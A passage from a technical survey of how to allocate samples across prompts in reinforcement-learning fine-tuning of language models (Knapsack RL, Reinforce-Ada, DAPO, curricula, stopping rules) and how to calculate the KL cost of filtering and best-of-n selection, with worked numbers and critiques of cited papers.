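A separate test of the allocation used one run of each variant. Replacing the allocation with a fixed eight samples per prompt raised the number of responses from 3.0 to 4.3 million and lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 49.3%. The 30% reduction in responses with the allocation is plausible because it follows directly from the lower sample counts. Less noise in each prompt's gradient cannot explain the allocation's higher accuracy, because the fixed version gave every prompt at least as many samples. The 1.6-point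 difference may also be chance, since it is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs.

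## Sampling until a prompt gives a learning signal, and when to stop

An allocation that minimizes total gradient noise can still leave a prompt with responses that all pass or all fail. Such a zero-variance group gives no gradient in GRPO, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to get at least one pass and one failure from as many prompts as possible. For a prompt with pass rate p, a group of n samples contains both results with probability 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. Li and colleagues show that sampling until both results appear takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 samples on average. In the worked set, that is 5.25 samples at pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, 20 at 0.05 and 200 at 0.005. A 90% chance of getting both results takes more samples than the average, about 229 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 460 at 0.005.

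### How often groups give no signal

Koyluoglu measured the share of zero-variance groups while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen mathematics prompts. The share was 62% with four samples per prompt, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the sample count removes only about a fifth of these groups, because most of them come from prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

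The reason groups give no learning signal changes as the model improves. In the 7-billion-parameter run by Li and colleagues that began with almost all failures, groups with only passes rose to 40% of the total after about 600 updates, while groups with only failures stayed near 20%.

Xiong and colleagues argue that many zero-variance groups result from drawing too few samples, not from impossible or trivial prompts. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 26.5% of the time on a single try but solved 81.3% of the same problems at least once in 256 tries. They understate the problem when they write that, at a pass rate of 0.1, eight samples all fail 19% of the time; the correct figure is 43%.

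The problem mostly affects pass-or-fail rewards. Koyluoglu found that 68% of groups had zero variance on a coding task where a program had to pass every test, but only 1.1% did for a research agent whose reports earned partial credit.

### Valuing the chance of a mixed group

Knapsack RL, the method of Li and colleagues, takes its name from the problem of filling a bag with the most valuable items that fit. Each item is a prompt paired with a sample count n. Its weight is n and its value is

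[1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n] × p(1 − p)².

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group, and the second estimates how much one update would raise the pass rate. Li and colleagues derive the second factor from a simple model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. With the learning rate and advantage both set to 1, a training step that reinforces the correct answer raises the pass rate p by about p(1 − p)². This is a first-order estimate that drops a smaller term, and it is largest at a pass rate of one third.

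The method gives each prompt between 2 and 128 samples and finds the best combination by dynamic programming, which takes one or two seconds per batch. The table shows the result for the worked set, assuming the pass rates are known. The last column uses (1 − p)², the corresponding gain in log p, instead of p(1 − p)².

| Pass rate | Average of 8 samples | Average of 64 samples | Average of 64, valuing log p |
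|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 28 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 34 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 98 | 89 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 96 | 128 |

At a typical training budget of eight samples per prompt, the hardest prompt gets only the minimum, because sixty more samples would probably still produce no successes and the formula assigns a low value to success on that prompt. Knapsack RL therefore favours hard prompts only when the budget is large or the other prompts need little of it.

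Li and colleagues report that the method raised the share of samples in mixed groups by about 20–40%. This share can rise without many more prompts contributing. In the worked set with an average of eight samples, it rises from 51% to 68%, but the expected number of prompts with mixed groups rises only from 2.04 to 2.15. Most of the improvement comes from moving samples to a prompt that would probably have had a mixed group already.

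The value formula gives zero to a prompt with no recorded passes, so Knapsack RL needs its separate rule, which gives such prompts the leftover budget. In an example with eight prompts and 64 samples, one prompt has never passed, one has passed 90% of the time and six have always passed. The rule gives 29 samples to the prompt that has never passed and 23 to the one that has passed 90% of the time, instead of the 2 and 50 they would get without it. Removing the rule made training unstable and lowered the scores.

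The experiments trained four models for 1,000 updates each, and one run gave some prompts up to 93 samples. Knapsack RL's average score was higher than GRPO's by 3.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The printed gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is 2.7 points, but GRPO's average in that row doesn't match its benchmark scores. Recalculating that average in the same way as the other rows reduces the gain to 0.6. The claim that GRPO needs twice the computing power to match Knapsack RL is based on the 7-billion-parameter model, for which Knapsack RL scored 45.5 with an average of four samples and GRPO scored 45.2 with eight.

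Better coverage may not explain all of these gains. Li and colleagues write that the method does not bias the gradient, but their gradient formula adds up all responses without dividing by each prompt's sample count, so prompts with more samples count more in the objective. Large groups also required a change to GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a single pass among n samples gets an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 9.6 for a group of 93. The researchers capped advantages at 5 to keep training stable, which reduces the effect of the rare passes that large groups are meant to find.

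### Sampling in rounds

A developer can avoid estimating pass rates by sampling in rounds and checking the results after each one. In the sequential version of Reinforce-Ada, by Xiong and colleagues, every prompt in the batch receives a fixed number of samples per round until it meets an exit condition or reaches the sampling cap. One exit condition requires a set number of passes, and the balanced condition also requires a set number of failures.

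Prompts finish with different numbers of responses, so the method reduces each pool to a group of fixed size, with half passes and half failures where possible. In the main experiments, the cap was 32 and the final group had four responses. The baseline is p̂, the average reward over the whole pool.

To restore the weight that this trimming removes, the text of the paper multiplies the update by 1/p̂. But a balanced group has already changed the weight. The average of ∇log π is ∇p/p over accepted responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over rejected ones, so the expected update from a half-and-half group, before any correction, is about

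½ [(1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p)] ∇p.

For a hard prompt, this is close to ∇p/(2p), which is half the gradient of log p. The additional factor of 1/p̂ increases the weight on ∇p from roughly 1/(2p) to roughly 1/(2p²). At a pass rate of 0.005, the weight becomes 19,900 instead of 99.5. The algorithm as printed omits this factor, which brings it closer to the stated objective. The factor would be correct if the method chose the final group at random from the pool.

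Another version, Reinforce-Ada-Est, uses Xiong and colleagues' hybrid rule with n proportional to 1/√p and trains on every response. The table gives average scores on four sets of mathematics problems and the time per update. The times for the two models come from different hardware.

| Method | Score, 1.5B model | Seconds per update | Score, 7B model | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 samples | 45.3 | 102 | 53.3 | 236 |
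| GRPO, 8 samples | 46.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 47.3 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Rounds until enough passes | 46.1 | 228 | 54.2 | 333 |
| Rounds until enough of both | 47.6 | 290 | 54.6 | 375 |
| n proportional to 1/√p | 46.5 | 128 | 53.7 | 382 |

The balanced version had the highest score for both models, although in the paper's text the 1/√p version ranks first for the smaller one. The balanced version averaged roughly 8 to 10 samples per prompt and slightly outscored GRPO with 16. However, each update took 2.8 times as long as with four-sample GRPO. The 1/√p version drew about as many samples in a single round and took only 1.3 times as long, so most of the extra time probably comes from running rounds one after another and waiting for the slowest response in each. By extrapolation from these times, 16-sample GRPO would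 take about 180 seconds per update and would therefore reach nearly the same score as the balanced version in less time.

The balanced version's advantage over four-sample GRPO grew when the training set contained only harder prompts, those that the untrained model had solved once or twice in 16 tries. It rose from 2.3 to 3.6 points for the smaller model and from 1.3 to 2.6 for the larger one.

Requiring failures as well as passes takes more samples late in training. After about 300 updates, the number of samples per prompt began to rise again because the 1.5-billion-parameter model seldom failed. The value formula in Knapsack RL would discourage sampling for these rare failures, since it gives a mixed group at a pass rate of 0.995 about 1/200 the value of one at 0.005. Yet the balanced condition scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than the passes-only condition on all four models that Xiong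 and colleagues tested, so failures on fairly easy prompts seem to have some value.

### Discarding groups or choosing prompts

DAPO, a training system from 2025, keeps the number of samples per prompt fixed, discards zero-variance groups, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Xiong and colleagues object that this biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. But it adds no such bias compared with GRPO at the same group size, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. DAPO is closer to GRPO with a larger batch, and its main disadvantage is the compute spent on discarded samples.

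Koyluoglu's Thompson-sampled curriculum is designed to avoid that waste by choosing prompts before generating any responses. It uses the nine difficulty bins described earlier and keeps a normal distribution for each bin's reward spread, the standard deviation of rewards within a group. To choose a prompt, it draws a value from every distribution and takes a random prompt from the bin with the highest draw. It then uses the results to update that bin's distribution. The distributions of unused bins slowly widen, so the method eventually samples from those bins again.

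The comparison with random prompt selection is unusually careful. Koyluoglu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model in ten batch configurations, tuned the learning rate for each method in each configuration, and ran every setting twice, for 168 runs. The curriculum scored higher in seven of the ten configurations, and its average advantage was 0.64 points, about 2.5 standard errors above zero. Its best score was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random selection and 37.5% for the untrained model.

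The result depended strongly on how each update divided its samples. Random selection did best with few prompts and many samples for each, which makes mixed groups more likely. The curriculum already chooses prompts that tend to give mixed groups, and it did best with 32 prompts and four samples each. With four prompts and 16 samples each, random selection was ahead by 0.33 points. When both methods used the same learning rate, the average gain was 0.26 points at 10⁻⁵ and 1.31 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Other papers on allocation rarely tune these settings separately for each method, so differences of one or two points in their results could come from the settings.

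The next table compares five methods, each run for 250 updates with eight prompts per update and eight samples per prompt. The fixed-weight method never uses prompts that the untrained model solved in none or all of eight attempts, and it favours the harder of the remaining prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups in training | Raw samples per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
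| Removing prompts with 0 or 8 passes before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights on bins | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

DAPO needed 2.1 times as many samples as the curriculum to reach about the same accuracy. But the curriculum first uses 303,760 samples to sort prompts into bins, a step DAPO does not need. The curriculum then saves about 18,000 samples per run, so it takes 17 runs on the same model and prompts to make up for the samples used in sorting. For a single short run, DAPO uses fewer samples in total.

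Reducing the number of zero-variance groups did not reliably improve accuracy. Across the ten configurations, the share that the curriculum removed did not correlate with its gain. How much difficulty varied within an update predicted the gain much better (a correlation of 0.88), but deliberately increasing that variation helped less than the correlation suggested. In one configuration, the gain fell from 2.0 to 0.5 points when Koyluoglu doubled the rank of the adapter, the small set of added weights that training adjusts. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 64 prompts per update, the curriculum and random selection ended with equal accuracy.

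Most of the improvement came from solving familiar problems more consistently. The model solved 15.1% of test problems in all 16 attempts with the curriculum, compared with 14.2% with random selection. It solved 75.0% at least once with the curriculum and 75.5% with random selection. A method that concentrates on medium difficulty will therefore probably do little to help a model solve new problems.

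Koyluoglu summarizes two other methods from 2026. HORA redistributes a fixed number of samples across a fixed batch of prompts. Pilot-Commit uses some samples to estimate pass rates and the rest on prompts whose estimated rates fall in a middle range. It reportedly needs 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer samples than DAPO to reach a target accuracy. Like DAPO, it has to generate responses to a prompt before rejecting it.

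### Planning each sample, or learning from groups of prompts

In principle, choosing which prompt to sample next based on all earlier results is better than fixing each prompt's sample count in advance. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, calculate an adaptive plan before training. Every prompt starts with a uniform prior, which each result updates. The method works backwards from the end of the budget to find the best prompt to sample next for every possible set of results, and stores the answers in a table.

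The table grows quickly. Unless the method treats equivalent sets of results as one, four prompts sharing 16 samples have about 735,000 possible sets, and eight prompts sharing 64 have about 27 quadrillion, so the plan is practical only for very small batches. Looking up the next prompt takes almost no time, but each choice depends on the previous result, so the samples in a batch cannot all run in parallel.

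Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tested six definitions of a useful result. The best overall maximizes the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. With this definition, accuracy improved in all 14 combinations of model and dataset under ordinary GRPO, by 4.2 points on average, and in every combination under Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The researchers chose the definition by comparing test scores, which may exaggerate the gains for ordinary GRPO. The definition is also risky for pools with incorrect reference answers, because a single prompt that cannot pass keeps the smallest variance at zero, and the plan may keep sampling it.

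In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by how often at least one of eight recent samples passed. A bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its own choices, then picks a sample count for each group while keeping the average at four. A penalty per sample rises when the method uses too many samples and falls when it uses too few.

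The paper's theory gives the familiar square-root rule for minimizing gradient noise, but its bandit algorithm gets the average training loss as feedback, not the noise. In GRPO, advantages average to zero for any group size if the model has not changed since sampling. The loss may therefore carry little information about which sample count is best.

Even so, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 5.4 to 6.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO for three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These figures use the best checkpoint from each run. Another method in the same paper kept sample counts equal but gave harder groups more weight in the loss, and it gained 4.9 to 7.4 points. This experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer uneven sampling to uneven weights.

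### When to stop sampling a prompt

Suppose a developer samples a prompt until it first passes or reaches a cap of c samples. The chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)^c, and the expected number of samples is

(1 − (1 − p)^c)/p.

At a pass rate of 0.005 and a cap of 64 samples, a prompt uses 55 samples on average and has a 27% chance of a pass. The last column of the next table gives the estimated chance that the next sample passes after c failures, using the prior that Koyluoglu fitted to a pool of mathematics problems.

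| Cap | Chance of a pass at p = 0.05 | Expected samples | Chance of a pass at p = 0.005 | Expected samples | Estimated chance on the next sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 6.7 | 4% | 7.9 | 3.7% |
| 32 | 81% | 16.1 | 15% | 29.6 | 1.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 19.2 | 27% | 54.9 | 0.5% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 20.0 | 47% | 94.7 | 0.25% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 20.0 | 72% | 144.6 | 0.13% |

As with quotas, the cap has no effect on efficiency if the pass rate p is known, since a success takes 1/p samples on average under any cap. Caps are useful because p is unknown and each failure makes a low p more likely.

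This suggests a stopping rule. Let v be the value of a first pass on this prompt, and let λ be the value that one more sample would add on the best alternative prompt. With a Beta prior with parameters α and β, the estimated chance of a pass after m failures is α/(α + β + m). Sampling should stop when

v × α/(α + β + m) < λ.

Suppose the best alternative has a 2% chance of producing an equally valuable first pass. Under the fitted prior, the developer should stop after 16 failures, or after 81 if a pass on the hard prompt is worth five times as much. More failures can only lower the estimate, so while the model stays the same, the developer has no reason to return to a prompt that has fallen below the threshold unless λ falls. The value of v depends on the objective, since a first pass is worth much more under log p than under the plain pass rate.

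A developer who samples in rounds can apply the rule after each round, but should use few rounds because each one adds waiting time. For a mixed group, the same calculation works for very easy prompts with passes and failures swapped, usually with a much smaller v.

### Prompts that have never passed

The stopping rule applies to one version of the model. A prompt that was not worth sampling may become worthwhile as training changes the model, and researchers disagree about what to do with it in the meantime.

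Some pipelines set aside prompts that have produced no passes. GVM-RAFT gives them nothing from the main budget until a later pilot finds a pass. Xiong and colleagues criticize methods that lose hard prompts, but before their own training runs they removed every prompt that had failed 16 times out of 16. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a prompt is impossible. They later drew 5,000 prompts that the untrained model had solved once or twice in 16 tries, and 984 of these (19.7%) appeared never to pass. If each prompt had a true pass rate of 0.09, about that many would appear never to pass by chance. After training with the balanced version of Reinforce-Ada, the model passed 36.7% of the time on those 984 prompts, compared with 34.1% after GRPO and 34.9% after DAPO.

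Other methods postpone these prompts. MobileRL, which trains agents to operate phones, lowers a task's sampling weight after two epochs with no reward and removes it after three more, according to Koyluoglu. The Thompson-sampled curriculum never removes a bin, but it almost never draws from some of them. The bins of prompts that the untrained model never or always solved hold 51% of the prompts, about 19,500. They received 0.3% of the draws over 500 updates, or about 12 draws at eight prompts per update.

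Sampling can be worth continuing because many prompts start to pass during training. Koyluoglu cites a 2026 study of search agents in which about 20% of queries changed from zero to nonzero variance during a run. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment by Li and colleagues, 577 prompts passed at least once during Knapsack RL training but still counted as never solved at the end.

Those runs also show that the extra samples themselves contributed little. Under ordinary GRPO, 47.1% of never-solved prompts stayed in that category, compared with 43.4% under Knapsack RL. At the end, 3,793 of the 17,917 prompts were still unsolved with GRPO and 3,596 with Knapsack RL. Even with GRPO's eight samples per visit, more than half of the never-solved prompts changed category, some by luck and others probably because training on different prompts had improved the model.

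This favours postponing over either alternative. A developer can stop at the threshold, check the reference answer, and retest the prompt with a few samples once the model has improved. If each update uses 2,048 samples, setting aside 5% allows eight samples each for about 12 prompts, so retesting a backlog of 3,800 prompts would take about 300 updates. Eight samples would include at least one pass for about a third of prompts with a pass rate of 0.05, but for only 4% of those with a pass rate of 0.005.

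## Calculating selection pressure and KL cost for each prompt

Allocation rules, quotas and caps decide how many accepted responses each prompt contributes, but how unusual those responses are for the model depends mainly on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.8, accepted responses look much like the model's ordinary ones, but at 0.005, training on an accepted response pushes the model towards something it writes once in 200 attempts. The KL cost measures how much the accepted responses to each prompt differ from the model's ordinary ones. The worked-set figures below and the derivations with no named source are original calculations.

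### The cost of the filter alone

Let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y. Filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted responses unchanged. Their total probability is p, so each one's new probability is π(y)/p. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. That ratio is 1/p for every accepted response, so the cost is

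ln(1/p) = −ln p.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give this derivation and prove that nothing that always passes the filter can cost less. If g is the filtered distribution and q is any other distribution that contains only accepted responses, then

KL(q‖π) = −ln p + KL(q‖g).

The last term is never negative, so ranking or rewriting the accepted responses can only add to the filter's cost.

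The KL divergences for the four prompts in the worked set are 0.22, 1.61, 3.00 and 5.30 nats. The difference between two prompts is the logarithm of the ratio of their pass rates, so a 160-fold ratio becomes a difference of 5.08 nats. Real filters can produce larger divergences. When Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from Gemma-2B to contain the word "amazing", about 0.23% of samples passed, which gives a divergence of 6.1 nats.

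The pass rates of successive filters multiply, so their KL costs sum. In the earlier example of three independent filters, the total is 0.32 nats for the easy prompt and 3.61 nats for the hard one.

The number of raw samples does not appear in the formula because each accepted response comes from the same distribution whether a developer draws 64 samples or 6,400. Extra samples only give the prompt more weight in a pooled dataset, which changes the dataset's averages. In the worked example, the average KL cost per accepted response is 0.64 nats under equal allocation and 2.53 nats under equal quotas, although each prompt's KL cost is the same in both.

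Removing duplicates is an exception. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that keeping one copy of each accepted output favours rare outputs over common ones. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable solutions, which make up 90% and 10% of its accepted responses. With enough samples, deduplication leaves one copy of each and adds 0.51 nats to the KL cost. More samples change the distribution here because they make the rare solution more likely to appear.

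The formula also requires the pass rate of the model that the KL cost is measured against. If a second round of training starts from a model that now passes 40% of the time, filtering its responses has a KL cost of 0.92 nats relative to that model. Relative to the original model, whose pass rate was 0.005, the KL cost is at least 5.30 nats. Hints cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt raised the pass rate, but the texts were more alike and tended to use the word near the start. The KL cost of filtering such responses is −ln p, where p is the pass rate without the hint, plus a term for how the hint changed the distribution of accepted responses.

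### Estimating the cost from the number of attempts

A developer who samples until the first pass can estimate −ln p without estimating p. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that if the first pass comes on sample M, the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

averages exactly −ln p. The sum is zero if the first sample passes. The obvious alternative, which estimates p as 1/M and takes the logarithm, is too low for hard prompts. At p = 0.005, it averages 4.74 nats instead of 5.30.

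The estimate for a single prompt is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats when p is small. Sampling until the prompt has k passes reduces this noise. If the kth pass comes on sample N, the sum 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1) is also an unbiased estimate, and for k = 8 its standard deviation is about 0.36 nats. Its unbiasedness follows from differentiating the total probability of all possible values of N with respect to k.

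If the number of samples is capped, no finite estimate of the KL cost −ln p can be unbiased for every pass rate p, because its average stays finite as p approaches zero while −ln p grows without limit. Leaving out the prompts that reached the cap underestimates the average cost across prompts, because those prompts mostly have the highest KL costs.

### Using a rejected response when none passes

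Some pipelines need one response for every prompt and use a rejected one if nothing passes. Best-of-n does this automatically when the score is only pass or fail. The chance that at least one of n samples passes is a = 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probability of every accepted response is therefore multiplied by a/p, and that of every rejected response by (1 − a)/(1 − p). Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives a cost of

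a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Unlike the cost of filtering alone, this one depends on n. The table shows it in nats.

| Pass rate | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | Limit, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 3.24 | 5.23 | 5.30 |

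The hardest prompt has the lowest KL divergence with eight samples but the highest with 256. The low value at small n doesn't mean the data is good, because most of it is ordinary failures. Even at n = 64, the pipeline uses a failure 73% of the time and a highly unusual success the other 27%. Discarding the failures raises the KL divergence of this prompt's data from 0.87 to 5.30 nats, although the successes are the same.

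The KL cost can also level off at large n when scores are not pass-or-fail. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. They prove that its KL cost never exceeds the limit it approaches as n grows. They also give an upper bound on the cost, the average of ln n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, which a developer can estimate from those probabilities alone. This bound exceeds the large-n limit by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

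For a pass-or-fail score with the strongest possible preference for passes, the quantity to average is ln(n/K) if K of the n samples pass and zero if none do. For the hardest prompt at n = 64, the average is 1.11 nats, while the exact value is 0.87.

### Adding a ranking

Many pipelines also score the accepted responses and keep the best. Let u be the share of accepted responses that score lower than a given one. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of m multiplies the probability of a response at u by m·u^(m−1), a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The average of ln u for the chosen response is −1/m, so the ranking costs ln m − (m − 1)/m. Together with the filter, the best of m accepted responses costs

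−ln p + ln m − (m − 1)/m.

The ranking term is 0.19 nats for m = 2, 0.64 for m = 4 and 1.20 for m = 8.

If every prompt gets n raw samples, any accepted response ranks above any rejected one, and scores decide the order within each group, then all responses fall in a single order without ties and the procedure is ordinary best-of-n. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n whatever the pass rate, or 3.17 nats at n = 64. The table divides this total, using the KL divergence from the previous table as the filter's part.

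| Pass rate | Filter | Ranking accepted responses | Ranking rejected responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2.95 | 0.00 | 3.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 3.17 |
| 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 3.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 3.17 |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. On the easiest prompt, nearly all the selection pressure comes from the score, so errors in the score matter most there. At a pass rate of 0.05, the filter accounts for most of the pressure. On the hardest prompt, most of the pressure comes from choosing the highest-scoring sample among those that failed the filter.

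Fine-tuning pipelines usually discard prompts with no accepted response, which makes the total KL costs unequal. The KL cost of keeping the best accepted response out of 64 raw samples is then 3.17, 3.17, 3.34 and 5.30 nats on the four prompts. The hardest prompt rarely has a second accepted response to compare with the first, so almost all of its KL cost comes from the filter.

With equal quotas, the KL divergence depends on the pass rate across the whole range of pass rates. Keeping the best of four accepted responses adds the same 0.64 nats to every prompt, for totals of 0.86, 2.25, 3.63 and 5.93 nats. To put as much pressure on the easiest prompt as the filter alone puts on the hardest, a developer would have to choose the best of about 434 accepted responses. Equal quotas therefore balance the number of examples per prompt but leave the selection pressure very uneven.

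### Why the best-of-n formula is an upper bound

Many papers use ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. If the possible responses are arranged by score along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a segment as long as its probability, then best-of-n draws n random points and picks the highest. The formula counts every shift towards higher points, including shifts within a segment, which add nothing to the true KL divergence because every point in a segment stands for the same response.

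Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from 0.5 to 1, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. The example is the same as the pass-or-fail calculation above with p = 0.5.

The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two independent responses are identical. For long solutions sampled at an ordinary temperature, that chance is usually tiny, so the formula is accurate. It fails when the best response is already likely. If that response has probability p, the error grows roughly as log(np) once n is much larger than 1/p.

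Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses ε, the original model's probability of the response that best-of-n selected:

(1 − ε)^n [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ln([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε).

The developer computes ε from the token probabilities and averages the result over repeated selections for the same prompt. At n = 64, the estimator gives 0.69 nats for ε = 0.5, 2.29 for ε = 0.1 and 3.17 for ε = 0.01. It never exceeds the value from the standard formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true KL divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

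They also compared the estimates on four hand-picked prompts with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the standard formula already gave values well above the estimator's at n of about 20. Four hand-picked prompts can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that the same n can give different KL divergences on different prompts.

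The estimator assumes that no two different responses have the same score, which is false for most filters. For example, two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can have no sentence in common and both score 1. Each has a tiny ε, so at n = 64 the estimator returns 3.17 nats even on the easiest prompt in the worked set, where the true KL cost is 0.22 nats. When the pipeline breaks ties at random, the developer should instead calculate the KL cost from the probability of each score. If a judge gives its top mark to 30% of the accepted responses, the KL cost of ranking them by that mark is at most −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, however many responses there are.

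The standard KL formula is still an upper bound when scores tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this by writing scores as functions of exponential random variables, for which the formula is exact. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and a function that creates ties generally reduces it.

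### The cost of the data and the KL of the trained model

All the KL divergences calculated so far are for the selected data. A model trained on that data has its own KL divergence from the original model, which may be smaller or larger. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so the trained model can still produce responses that the filter would reject. Their keyword model's pass rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6% after training with a method that kept drawing new samples from the model as it changed, whereas the filtered data had a pass rate of 100%.

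These pass rates give a lower bound on the model's KL divergence. If the pass rate rises from p to a, the divergence is at least the two-part expression for the rejected-response case, because grouping responses into passes and failures cannot increase KL. For the keyword model, the bound is 1.85 nats, compared with 6.1 for the filtered data. The model's actual divergence could be much higher, since the bound ignores changes within each group.

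Training can also move the model further from the original than the filter's KL cost suggests. Suppose that a hard prompt has one accepted response, 500 tokens long, to which the original model assigned an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. If the model trains on this response until it reproduces it every time, its KL divergence from the original on this prompt is 150 nats, although the filter's KL cost was only 5.30 nats. The filter's KL cost accounts for all the responses that could have passed, but the model trained on only one. Sampling more accepted responses makes such memorization less likely without changing the filter's KL cost.

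The KL cost also depends on the training method. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model minimizes KL(g‖model), which becomes large if the model neglects any part of the filtered distribution g. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, from the model to a target that approaches g as the penalty shrinks. This divergence is large when the model gives responses outside the target, but can stay small when the model drops many acceptable ones. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions, even though it diverges much more from the original model.

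Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of objectives between the two directions to train models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Objectives near the fine-tuning end gave the highest chance of at least one proof in 256 attempts, and those near the other end gave the highest chance on a single attempt. Two models trained with the same filter can therefore end at different distances from the original model. Training on one prompt also affects others, so even a prompt with no accepted responses can have a large model KL.

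### Measuring each prompt, and what averages hide

A trained model's KL divergence from the original model on a given prompt has to be measured on that prompt. The simplest method samples responses from the trained model and averages the log of each response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is unbiased but noisy and sometimes negative. Their alternative sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then averages over responses. This estimate is also unbiased, but it is never negative and never noisier than the simple one. It requires both models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only the sampled ones.

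They tested both estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The average KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of that average was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for theirs. A popular third estimator, which adds a correction to keep every value positive, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It was noisiest on neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model had made some of the original model's likely reviews very rare.

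If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 nats for the average over 512 prompts implies about 3.6 nats for a typical single prompt. One sample per prompt therefore gives a good average but almost no information about any one prompt. Reducing the error on a single prompt to 0.25 nats would take about 210 samples with the simple estimate and about 100 with the better one.

Amini and colleagues note that researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts, and the constraint in Mroueh's analysis also limits only the average. Suppose that 254 prompts in a batch have a divergence of 6 nats and two have 60. The average is 6.42. With one sample per prompt and noise like that in the GPT-2 experiment, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.23, so the extra 0.42 could be mistaken for noise. If the logged average is over responses instead of prompts, moving samples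 to hard prompts will also change it, even if the model stays the same.

A more useful log groups prompts by their original pass rate and records each group's median, 95th percentile, largest value and number of samples. The largest values need to be measured again with fresh samples. With one sample per prompt and the same noise, the highest of 256 estimates would be about 10 nats too high by chance, even if every prompt had the same true divergence.

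## Choosing between more samples and stricter selection

Selecting better responses uses raw samples and increases KL divergence. A developer can use a fixed sampling budget for more prompts, more raw samples per prompt, or more training updates with fresh samples. The developer can also raise the filter's threshold or keep fewer of the accepted responses. Neither change requires extra sampling, but both shrink the training set unless the developer draws more samples.

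### A threshold compared with best-of-16

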